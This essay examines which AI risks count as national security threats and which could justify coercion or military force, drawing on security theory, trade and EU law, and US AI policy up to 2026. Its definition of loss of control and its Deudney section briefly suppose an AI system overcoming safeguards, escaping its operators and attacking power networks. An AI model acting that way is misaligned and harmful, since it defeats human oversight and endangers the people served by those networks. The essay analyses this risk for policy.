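# Which AI risks count as national security threats, and which could justify coercion or military force

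## What "national security" means and what the label permits

National security is the protection of a state's most important values from grave threats. Political independence and territory have long counted among those values. People disagree about whether prosperity, a technological lead, social stability or democratic institutions also count. That disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence, because governments, companies and scholars apply the term "national security" to AI risks as different as attacks on power grids, help with biological weapons, the loss of an economic lead to a rival, and machines that escape human control.

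Labeling an AI risk a national security threat has practical consequences. The political scientist David Baldwin (1997) observed in *The concept of security* that over the previous fifty years the concept had been used to justify war, the suspension of civil liberties and massive shifts of resources. On the narrow view, national security covers only the state's sovereignty and territory and the physical safety of its people. The broad view adds other concerns, such as economic strength and democratic institutions. Other writers hold that security should mean protecting humanity's survival, and others that most AI harms should be handled under ordinary law.

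A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Uplift is the added ability to do harm that a person gains from using an AI system. A model that helps a novice break into a network they could not have broken into alone provides uplift, while one that only repeats what any search engine finds provides very little. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop them. In the Washington talk *National Security & Defense*, Kelly (2025) distinguished active loss of control, where a powerful model overcomes its safeguards, from passive loss, where people cede meaningful oversight or lose the capacity to judge for themselves. Passive loss involves no attacker, so it is hard to describe in terms of threat and defence.

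### Wolfers on acquired values

The classic account of national security is Arnold Wolfers's *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952), which defines security in two senses. Objectively, security is the absence of threats to acquired values, and subjectively, it is the absence of fear that someone will attack those values. The word "acquired" restricts the definition to what a state already has. A government that tries to gain territory or spread its ideology is pursuing a different goal, and may accept less security to reach it.

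A state's fear of attack may not match the danger it faces. After the First World War, France demanded extra guarantees, arguing that its situation was exceptionally dangerous, while other powers in the League of Nations suspected hysteria and wanted an objective evaluation. Wolfers conceded that nobody can objectively measure the chance of a future attack, and that we can tell who exaggerated and who was complacent only in hindsight, and not always then. Estimating the chance is even harder for the gravest harms that people fear from AI, because there are no past cases to show how often they happen.

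Wolfers is better known for his warning about the term itself. In the 1930s, Americans who argued over the "national interest" mostly had economic welfare in mind. By 1952 the phrase had become practically a synonym for national security, and advocates adjusted their arguments to match. The St Lawrence Seaway was primarily an economic project, yet its defenders spoke mainly of its value for defence in wartime, and some opponents replied that an enemy could easily attack it. Wolfers feared that such phrases let everyone give a favoured policy "an attractive and possibly deceptive name". He also saw that the list of protected values tends to grow. A state that acquires a military base to protect an earlier possession then has the base to protect too, and he found no logical stopping point short of world domination.

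Wolfers thought the term had some meaning. People know roughly what a critic means by saying that a government neglects national security. But he asked anyone who appeals to national security to specify how much of it a nation should seek and by what means.

### Baldwin's seven questions

Baldwin amended the definition, then expanded that request into a list. He described security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values", which omits the word "threats" and so allows for measures that make damage less likely without reducing the danger itself. Building codes, for example, make earthquake damage less likely without preventing earthquakes. Similarly, an electricity company becomes safer when it disconnects its control systems from the internet, even though this doesn't change what any AI model can do.

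He asks whose security is meant, which values it protects, how much of it is needed, which threats it guards against, by what means, what must be given up for it, and over what period. Suppose a company releases a model that helps users break into the software that runs a power grid.

In a blackout, "for whom" might mean the electricity company, its customers, the state, or a neighbouring state on the same grid. "For which values" separates the deaths that follow when hospitals and heating fail from lost factory output, and on the narrow view only the deaths would count. Kelly notes that authoritarian systems such as China's often treat the regime's stability as part of national security, so a blackout could alarm the leadership there chiefly because of the unrest that might follow.

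Answering "from what threats" requires more detail than "the AI threat". Baldwin complained that Cold War talk of "the Communist threat" often left it unclear whether the speaker meant ideology, economics or armies. In the grid case, the danger might come from extortionists, a foreign intelligence service preparing for war, or a model acting without instructions. How much the model helps also depends on the attacker, since a criminal gang may gain a great deal from it while an intelligence service with its own skilled hackers may gain little.

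Absolute security is unattainable, so a government has to decide how much security is enough. It could aim to prevent every intrusion, for example, or only to ensure that engineers can repair any outage within a day. Baldwin rejects the view of Jacob Devers, an American general, that a nation only half secure is not secure at all.

The means could include repairing the software, checking who may use the model, banning it, or sabotaging a foreign developer's data centre. Baldwin warned that scholars who define the subject by military force prejudice the discussion in favour of military solutions. Every option has drawbacks. A ban, for example, would also take the model away from defenders, who might use it to find flaws in their own systems. The time period matters because a ban on one model protects the grid only until another developer releases something equally capable, whereas replacing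 the vulnerable software takes longer but gives lasting protection. Baldwin similarly notes that a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may keep the neighbours out for now, but befriending them may be better in the long run.

He did not require a full answer to all seven questions every time. A meaningful discussion needs at least some indication of the actors, the values, the degree of security and the threats. Comparing policies also requires specifying the means, the costs and the time period.

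Baldwin rejected the claim that security should override everything else. Defenders of that claim, following Thomas Hobbes, point out that people can enjoy no other good without security. Baldwin replied that the same is true of breathable air, water and food, yet nobody concludes that a society should spend without limit on any of them. The more security a state already has, the less additional security is worth. He also objected to stretching the concept to cover all of a state's acquired values, since it then means little more than national welfare and becomes "virtually useless for distinguishing among policy objectives". That objection does not settle which values national security should cover, but it does mean that anyone who wants to add more must justify them.

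### Securitization

Wolfers and Baldwin treat security as a condition that a state enjoys to a greater or lesser degree. The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, looked instead at how an issue comes to be labeled a security issue. Their main work, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998), presents security as a particular type of politics that actors can apply to many kinds of issue. They use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics.

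Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the parts of the process, and the power-grid case can illustrate each:

- The securitizing actor makes the claim. This is usually a person or body with authority, here perhaps an energy minister.
- The referent object is the thing that is to be kept secure. The minister might name the state, or the population that depends on the grid.
- The claimed threat is one to survival, and an urgent one: the model will soon allow small groups to black out whole regions in winter.
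- The audience accepts or rejects the claim. It may be the public, or a smaller circle of political, military or economic elites.
- The extraordinary measures are steps that normal rules would not allow, such as a secret order to shut the model down without a hearing.

Until the audience agrees, the minister has made only what the Copenhagen School calls a securitizing move. The issue is still subject to public debate and the usual political procedures.

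Securitization theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something rather than describes it, such as naming a ship. Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that a state representative who calls a development a "security" matter claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against it. Because the state and its elites ultimately define that right, he thought it was hard to stop them from using it for their own purposes. He was also wary of extending the term to problems such as environmental damage, because it still evokes defence and gives the state a leading role, which he thought was not always an improvement.

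In securitization theory, a claim that something is a security threat can succeed without being true. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) explains that Austin's speech acts have conditions under which they succeed or fail, and truth is not among them. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) likewise argues that an issue becomes securitized when people are persuaded that it is dangerous, whether or not it is. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, the American and British governments told their legislatures that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons. Both legislatures voted to authorize force, but the inspectors who searched the country afterwards found no militarily significant stocks. A real danger can also fail to alarm people. Critical Legal Thinking observes that traffic accidents kill many more people each year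 than terrorists do, yet only terrorism has served since 2001 to justify large-scale surveillance and continued warfare. Acceptance of the label shows only that the audience was persuaded, so other evidence is needed to establish whether the threat is real.

Stritzel objects that the theory does not say clearly which audience counts, when that audience is persuaded, or how the model applies to a dictator who needs nobody's agreement. A secret order to an AI company raises a similar problem in a democracy, because the only people who hear the argument may be a few officials and perhaps a judge. The theory also does not condemn every use of the label. Some critics of the Copenhagen School want governments to securitize climate change because they see no other way to mobilize enough resources.

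Security language also comes in milder forms. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed twenty-five American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. They found two kinds of security language in the government texts. One names an adversary, stresses urgency and supports exceptional measures such as secrecy. The other describes diffuse future risks and supports precautions such as safety margins. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk and regulation, although it mentioned national security, and a 2024 State Department statement used neither kind of security language. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it cannot show how common each kind is. A government can also use special powers even when its wording is mild. Biden's order invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry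 for national defence, to make AI developers report to the government.

### A ladder of responses

The table lists measures a state might take against an AI risk, from the mildest to the most severe, with a precedent for each. Most of the precedents come from outside AI.

| Response | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation and criminal law | The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into protected computers. |
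| Compulsory orders to companies | In March 2020 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make General Motors accept and prioritize federal contracts for ventilators. |
| Export controls and sanctions | In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. |
| Covert or cyber sabotage | Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. |
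| Armed force | In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before it had begun to operate. |

Coercive measures are binding state acts short of armed force, such as compulsory orders, export controls and sanctions. Criminal law also coerces people, but through general rules that a legislature sets in advance and courts apply case by case. Sabotage can fall on either side of the line between coercion and force. A cyber operation counts as a use of force if its effects are comparable to those of a military strike, even if no soldier crosses a border, but not if it only copies files.

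A measure's severity is distinct from how far it departs from normal rules, the departure the Copenhagen School describes. An export control can have large economic effects and still be fairly routine if it goes through a published rule-making process with industry comment. A secret order to a single domestic company is lower on the ladder of severity but may depart much further from normal politics.

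### Three separate questions

Wolfers held that decision-makers must choose which values to protect, how much protection to seek, and by what means. He thought that people are more likely to pass moral judgment on a whole course of action, ends and means together. For AI risks it helps to go step by step, because the measures on the ladder differ so much in gravity. Three questions need separate answers:

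1. Does the harm threaten something that national security protects?
2. Does it justify coercion?
3. Does it justify armed force?

A risk can count as a national security threat without justifying coercion, and coercion can be justified where military force is not. If the power-grid model could cause a long winter blackout, people might die, so it would threaten a protected value even on the narrow view. Whether an order to withdraw the model is justified also depends on other facts, including whether the order would work. If the developer has already published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it run, other people will have copies that an order to the developer cannot recall. The case for armed force would also depend on who is responsible, whether an attack is under way or about to happen, and what a strike could destroy.

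A state can still use coercion against an AI risk that does not threaten the values national security protects. For example, police can arrest a fraudster who uses an AI system to imitate a relative's voice and steal a family's savings. They can do this under ordinary criminal law, without invoking national security.

People most easily confuse the questions when the danger lies in the future. Pre-emptive action responds to an attack that is about to happen, while preventive action, such as Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, responds to a danger that may arise later. Wolfers asked his American readers whether they would start a preventive war, with all its evils, against the Soviet Union if they became convinced that nothing else could make them adequately secure. He left the moral verdict to others, but noted that even Hans Morgenthau, who preached that nations have a moral duty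 to preserve themselves, seemed to take it for granted that states should use naked force only in response to violent attack.

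## The narrow view: threats to sovereignty and to lives

The narrow view limits national security to sovereignty, territory and physical safety. Its supporters may still think that job losses or biased software do great harm, but they want other parts of government to deal with these problems.

The political scientist Stephen Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, defined security studies as the study of "the threat, use, and control of military force". Other writers wanted to include poverty, AIDS, drug abuse and environmental hazards. Walt replied that by the same logic pollution, child abuse and recessions could all count as threats to security. He thought such a broad definition would destroy the field's coherence and make each of those problems harder to solve. He was defining an academic field, not the powers of a government. He also acknowledged that states face other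 dangers, though he thought military threats were usually the most serious.

### The case for a short list

A short list of national security threats helps a government set priorities. Suppose a state laboratory has enough staff to test a new AI model for only one kind of danger before its release. It could check whether the model helps users make a nerve agent, ranks job applicants unfairly, or reproduces copyrighted novels. If all three are national security threats, the label gives the laboratory no reason to choose the nerve agent test. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist who opposed extending the term to the environment, warned in 1990 that if everything that reduces human well-being is a security threat, the term becomes "a loose synonym of 'bad'" (quoted in E-International Relations).

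States also build their security bodies to deal with hostile and violent people. Deudney described military organizations as secretive, centralized and extremely hierarchical, with a professional staff trained to kill and destroy. An intelligence service may be good at tracing a foreign hacker, but it has no special skill in judging whether hiring software treats older applicants fairly. Working closely with such bodies can change how people see a problem. Walt noted that much of the early research on nuclear strategy came from think tanks such as the RAND Corporation. He suggested that their ties to the US Defense Department may have led researchers to take too military a view, and the early work paid little attention to diplomacy.

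A narrow definition also limits exceptional powers, including the power to keep secrets. Walt observed that people often write about national security for political ends, and that classification makes this worse because the public cannot see the relevant information. If officials treated biased hiring software as a security threat, they could classify the test results, and rejected applicants would find it harder to prove discrimination.

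These arguments support a short list, but they don't fully determine what belongs on it. A short list could include technological leadership, for example. Deudney put safety from violence first because people who lose their lives can enjoy nothing else, but Baldwin's reply about air, water and food applies to his argument too. The narrow view therefore has better support from the arguments about institutions and powers than from any claim that violence is the worst harm.

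### Deudney's argument and AI accidents

Deudney made his case in *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security* (1990) and in a shorter version for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991. American politicians and researchers were then starting to describe environmental damage in the language of war. Deudney replied that environmental damage has little in common with organized violence, because the two differ in the type of threat, how far the problem is national, whether anyone intends the harm, and which organizations can deal with it. AI accidents are a good test of his argument because, like pollution, they involve no enemy.

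Deudney pointed out that disease and accidents kill people all the time, but nobody calls them threats to security, and people call an earthquake that destroys a city a natural disaster. Many AI accidents fit this pattern. If a hospital's AI system miscalculates drug doses and patients die, someone needs to find the fault, withdraw the software and compensate the families, and soldiers and spies could contribute very little to that work.

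Deudney also saw nothing distinctively national about environmental problems, since polluters and victims often live in the same country and pollution crosses borders. A faulty AI model could likewise harm people in its developer's country and abroad. Deudney feared that security language would direct attention to foreigners. Americans might worry more about deforestation in Brazil than about restoring their own forests, and in an extreme case a state might treat a neighbour's pollution as grounds for intervention. Similarly, Americans who regard AI accidents as a national security threat might worry about careless Chinese laboratories and overlook companies at home.

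The comparison with pollution works less well when an AI system behaves like an attacker. Deudney wrote that threats of violence are highly intentional, because organizations mobilize, buy weapons and fight with fairly definite aims. Pollution is mostly a side effect of other activities. Some AI systems might adapt to the people trying to stop them, which pollution does not do. The House Republican Policy Committee warned in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) of AI that can find unknown software flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input. If such a system escaped its operators and began to break into power companies' networks, its developer would have intended no harm, but the engineers defending those networks would still face something that chose targets and looked for ways around their defences.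 They would need many of the skills they use against a foreign hacking unit.

Deudney also argued that protecting the environment involves everyone, because people have to change how they build houses, farm land and design factories. By contrast, only a few companies develop frontier models. A government could concentrate on a small number of sites, so central control is more practical for AI than for pollution. That does not mean a security agency should exercise this control, since civil aviation authorities also supervise a handful of large manufacturers.

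Deudney's argument applies well to ordinary AI failures and less well to loss of control. It also shows that the narrow view needs to specify which kinds of threat count, as well as which values are protected. An earthquake endangers people's physical safety, so a definition based on values alone would include it. Deudney leaves it out because no hostile actor causes it. An AI system that has escaped control and attacks networks is a borderline case because it acts like an enemy, although nobody sent it.

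Deudney's practical warnings apply even there. Security language creates urgency, but the public's patience in a crisis is short and crash programmes often turn out badly. His example was the American response to the energy crisis of the 1970s, which included a failed plan for synthetic fuels and confusing price controls. He also doubted that force would help against pollution, because any state industrialized enough to be a major polluter is a poor target for military coercion. The United States and China, which host the leading AI developers and have nuclear weapons, are poor targets too.

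### Tests in trade law and EU law

Judges have had to define security because governments invoke it to escape legal obligations. The ruling closest to the narrow view came from a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia relied on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that each state judges for itself whether the exception applies. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review Russia's claim.

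The panel rejected both arguments. It held that essential security interests are narrower than security interests in general. They concern the basic functions of the state: protecting its territory and population from external threats, and keeping law and public order at home. The panel divided the decision between itself and the state:

1. The panel decides whether a war or other emergency exists and whether the state acted during it. Political or economic differences are not enough on their own.
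2. The state decides which essential security interests are at stake, but it must do so in good faith and explain them. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific the explanation must be.
3. The panel checks whether the measures are at least plausible as a way of protecting those interests.
4. If they are, the state decides whether the measures are necessary.

Russia won. The UN General Assembly had recognized by December 2016 that the situation involved armed conflict, and the panel found Russia's vague explanation "minimally satisfactory" in those circumstances. The panel said a state would fail the test if, for example, it relabelled ordinary trade interests as essential security interests. A government that blocked imports of a neighbour's AI chips only to protect its own chip makers would therefore fail, but it would probably pass if the two states were fighting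 and it feared that the chips contained hidden means of sabotage.

The ruling's practical force is limited. The Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* reports that later panels also refused to let states judge the exception entirely for themselves. The United States appealed some of those panels' reports in early 2023. The WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so the appeals left those reports without legal effect. At the time of the foundation's analysis, WTO members had adopted only one panel report on the subject.

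The Court of Justice of the European Union used a wider definition in *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), a case about French and Belgian rules that made telecommunications companies keep traffic and location data, which show whom people contact, when and from where. The court linked national security to the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. It said that protecting national security includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilize a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially those that directly threaten the population or the state, such as terrorism.

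Protecting economic and social structures goes beyond the narrow view, but the court set the threshold so high that even serious disturbances of public security do not meet it. A hostile operation that used AI to shut down a country's payment system might meet it, but a gradual fall in demand for translators would not.

The threshold matters because it determines which powers a government may use. The court held that a state may not order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. A state may order this to counter a serious threat to national security, but only if it has solid grounds for believing that the threat is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, which the government can extend if the threat persists. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to review the order.

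The WTO panel let the state decide whether a measure was necessary once the other conditions were met. The EU court did not leave that decision to the state. It limits what a government may do even after the government has proved that a threat to national security is real, so under the EU approach that proof does not by itself justify coercion.

### How governments have drawn the line

The Trump administration endorsed a shorter list in its 2025 National Security Strategy. It complained that earlier strategies had defined the national interest so broadly that almost nothing fell outside it, and it promised to focus on core interests. Yet the strategy's aims include a strong economy, a large industrial base and American leadership in AI. The administration narrowed the range of regions and causes the United States takes on more than the range of values it wants to protect.

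In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. It said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Dropping bias fits the narrow view, but fraud and child abuse are crimes against individuals, and the EU court would not normally class even very serious cases as threats to national security.

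In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center tests models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and examines foreign AI systems for hidden access and malign influence. These tasks fit the narrow view. The department also gave the center the economic aims of helping American standards dominate abroad and resisting foreign regulation of American companies.

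President Trump set a narrower threshold for frontier models in an executive order of June 2, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the process in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Federal agencies develop classified tests of AI models' abilities in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

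The definition depends on cyber capability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone create a dangerous pathogen but was poor at hacking. On the narrow view that is a gap, since a pathogen could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. The secrecy of the tests also raises Walt's concern, because the public cannot easily check whether the threshold is sensible, although agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers.

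The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of AI models, and relies instead on ordinary criminal law. The lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) describe it as light-touch and note that it directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The administration thus accepted that some models raise national security concerns without concluding that it should coerce their developers.

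Economic concerns affected even this limited measure. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid worries that it could hold back American companies. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed version gave the Secretary of Commerce a role in the consultations.

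The voluntary scheme may become compulsory. The law firm Skadden suggests in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that it could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. A compulsory system could use the same classified tests, although the order itself does not authorize compulsion.

### Which AI risks pass

The table applies the narrow view to the main AI risks, assuming that each harm happens on a large scale. Whether current models make such harm likely is a separate empirical question.

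| AI risk | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Passes | A hostile user could kill large numbers of people. |
| Attacks on power, water or hospitals | Passes | People die when essential services fail, and an attacker causes the failure. |
| A rival's military advantage | Passes | The rival could use it to threaten territory or independence. |
| An AI system that escapes control and attacks networks | Borderline | It endangers lives and behaves like an attacker, but nobody intends the harm. |
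| Fatal errors in medical or transport software | Fails | There is no attacker, and safety regulators can deal with the fault. |
| Bias in hiring or lending | Fails | It treats people unfairly but does not endanger lives or independence. |
| Job loss | Fails | The harm is economic. |
| Copyright infringement | Fails | Owners can enforce their rights in court. |

Of the risks that pass the narrow test, a rival's military advantage is the hardest to define narrowly. Almost any commercial success in AI might one day help an army, and a government that counted every such success as a threat would soon adopt the broad view. Deudney considered a similar argument, that environmental damage might cause war by making some states stronger and others weaker. He replied that economic and military power were no longer so closely linked, and that Germany and Japan had grown much richer since the Second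 World War without causing wars. His reply suggests that a rival's larger share of the office software market should not count as a threat. It is less convincing for a model that can find flaws in military networks, because the same capability serves commercial and military purposes. Under a narrow test, a government would ask what the rival's armed forces could do with the system that they could not do before.

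### Slow harms and foreign influence

Critics of the narrow view point out that violence causes only a small share of early deaths. Hough, a writer on environmental security, cites 2022 *Lancet* figures of over 10 million deaths a year from pollution, about 100 times the number from war, terrorism and other political killings. An AI fault could also kill slowly and without an attacker. If a widely used diagnostic system missed early signs of cancer in some patients, thousands might die before anyone noticed the pattern. It seems arbitrary to call a terrorist attack with fifty victims a national security threat but not the diagnostic fault.

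Defenders reply that the label should depend on which methods would help, not on the number of deaths. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*, the political scientist Marc Levy thought the American response to ozone depletion in the late 1980s may have been so effective partly because people saw it as a public health and chemical hazard problem. Calling it a security threat would have changed neither the analysis nor the remedy, and might have drawn more attention to the cost of acting. Levy's explanation is tentative, and a single success does not prove that ordinary policy usually works. The reply also depends on having a capable civilian regulator. Where none exists, people who want action on a deadly AI fault may turn to the security agencies because nobody else has the staff or the budget. That is a good reason to create a regulator, but doing so could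 take years.

Foreign influence operations pose a different problem for the narrow view. A foreign intelligence service could use AI to run thousands of fake accounts before an election and help bring a friendly government to power. Nobody would be injured, but the state would lose some of its independence, which the narrow view is supposed to protect. A version of the view that covers only organized violence, as Deudney's does, excludes such an operation.

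The best reply is to stop requiring violence but still require a hostile actor. A foreign state's covert campaign against an election would then count, but false claims that citizens spread on their own or an open editorial in a foreign newspaper would not. This fits both legal definitions, since the WTO panel referred to external threats and the EU court referred to a country's constitutional and political structures.

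The change makes the narrow view easier to abuse. A government can accuse its domestic critics of working for a foreign power, and it is often hard to show who runs a set of accounts or whether the accounts changed any votes. The WTO panel's rule that a state must explain more the further it is from armed conflict offers some protection. Here, it would require a government to identify the operation, the foreign state behind it and the institution under attack before claiming special powers. Even then, exposing the accounts or prosecuting the people who run them might be enough, and neither step would restrict what the state's own citizens can publish.

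## The broad view: prosperity, technological lead and social stability

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States because it was supplying Israel with weapons during a war. Nobody attacked American territory, but drivers queued for fuel, prices rose sharply, and the government had to weigh its support for Israel against shortages at home. Supporters of the broad view think it is a mistake to define national security only in terms of violence, because that excludes the embargo. AI could produce a similar case. If a country's banks, hospitals and ministries all relied on one foreign company's models, the company's home government could threaten to cut off access to the models.

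The political scientist Richard Ullman, in *Redefining Security* (1983), argued that a purely military definition misleads governments in two ways. They neglect other dangers that may do more harm, and they militarize international relations, which makes everyone less secure in the long run. Florini and Simmons (1998), in *New Security Thinking*, quote the definition he proposed instead. A threat to national security is an action or sequence of events that meets either of two conditions:

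- It could make the lives of a state's inhabitants much worse, and do so "over a relatively brief span of time".
- It threatens "significantly to narrow the range of policy choices" open to the government, or to private persons, groups and companies.

The embargo and the threatened shutdown both narrow a government's choices. Ullman's definition also covers accidents. Suppose most of a country's banks used the same AI model to approve loans, and a fault made them all stop lending in the same week. Businesses could not pay wages, and living standards would fall fast, although no enemy had done anything. On the narrow view this is a matter for bank regulators, but on Ullman's view it could deserve the same attention from a head of government as a military crisis.

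How a state defines security affects where it directs attention and money. Florini and Simmons note that people often equate security with whatever deserves the state's time and resources. During the Cold War, the US National Security Council dealt largely with military issues, and Washington allocated development aid largely for geopolitical reasons. If the worst dangers are not military, a military definition of security misdirects resources. Florini and Simmons add that much of the "new" thinking of the 1990s returned to ideas from before the Cold War, when writers on security paid more attention to domestic affairs and non-military means.

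### The five sectors

The Copenhagen School's 1998 book divides security into five sectors. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| Sector | What people want to keep secure | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Military | The state's territory and armed forces | A rival uses AI to find flaws in military command networks. |
| Political | The state's authority, independence and system of government | A foreign service forges ministers' orders and paralyses a government. |
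| Economic | The economy's ability to meet basic needs | A shared fault stops bank lending across the country. |
| Societal | A collective identity, such as a language or religion | A small language disappears from public life because AI systems handle it badly. |
| Environmental | Species, habitats or the planet's living systems | Data centres drain a river basin. |

The sectors show where people make security claims, but a claim in any sector must still concern survival. According to the book, that condition is hardest to apply in the economic sector. Companies in a market economy must be free to fail, so a bankruptcy is not a security matter merely because it destroys a company. The survival of a whole national economy is more plausibly a security matter, but outside wartime an economy rarely faces collapse. A country is far from collapse when its AI companies lose customers to a foreign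 competitor.

### The claim that AI leadership is security

American officials and think tanks often claim that the United States must lead in AI to be secure. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it national policy to sustain "global AI dominance" as a means of promoting human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" itself a national security imperative.

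*Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025), from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, urged US intelligence agencies to make foreign technology and economic threats a top priority, to better protect the country's economic competitiveness. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 moved in that direction. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, it puts the Director of National Intelligence in charge of setting priorities for intelligence on foreign AI, including other countries' AI policies that could threaten American security.

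Yusuf Mahmood makes the case at greater length in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. His first heading is "AI Dominance Means National Security". He points out that AI systems have found thousands of flaws in supposedly secure infrastructure, and that companies no longer release their best models to the public. He expects AI to speed up weapons research and to help people make new biological weapons, though he says nobody knows when. He also warns that America could lose its lead, that attackers may gain more than defenders, that new capabilities spread quickly, and that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its models.

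Mahmood's proposed strategy has four parts: better government knowledge of AI, American leadership, denial of advanced AI to adversaries, and preparation for attacks that use AI. To secure American leadership, he wants faster adoption and fewer rules for infrastructure. To deny adversaries advanced AI, he wants tools to "track, assess, and potentially disable" foreign projects that develop dangerous capabilities. Disabling a foreign project could mean sabotage or even a military strike, so the strategy ranges from building permits to measures near the top of the ladder of responses. Mahmood does not specify how a project would be disabled or on what legal basis.

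### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the name comes from his attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, but the Force deals with AI in general. Trump told it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. The technological lead has itself become what the Copenhagen School calls a referent object, meaning something to be protected from threats.

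Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. His deputies are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which relays POLITICO's account of the charter, adds that members come from across the government, including the National Security Agency and the health department. DiMolfetta (2026) observes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Putting the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of such discussions is much easier to explain if AI leadership is a security matter.

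The Force's working agenda is narrower than the announcement. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the Force commissioned a study of three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Most of these concerns would pass the narrow test. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees, on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. Effects on jobs go to the Department of Labor.

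The Force has gained little coercive power so far. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, although they plan a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and other failures. The charter reportedly raises the possibility of making these warnings a legal duty, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority the role would carry.

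The Justice Department followed with its own task force. A memorandum dated October 13, which the department made public in November, cites a mandate that American leadership "be safeguarded against compromise". National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's targets as misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminal groups, and people or companies that commit fraud or other offences. The task force therefore connects fraud, which prosecutors already pursued, with technological leadership.

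### The leadership argument, premise by premise

Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). In his view, coming second increases the dangers from adversaries, while coming first helps America deal with them. The full argument needs five premises:

1. AI will give armed forces and intelligence services major advantages.
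2. The country with the strongest AI industry can turn it into the strongest military AI.
3. A rival that gained this advantage would use it to threaten the other state's territory, independence or people.
4. A lead lasts long enough to protect the country that holds it.
5. Policies that preserve the lead prevent more danger than they create.

The claim about military advantage is well supported for cyber operations but more speculative for weapons research. Mahmood acknowledges that the key capability for weapons research may arrive in one year or in ten.

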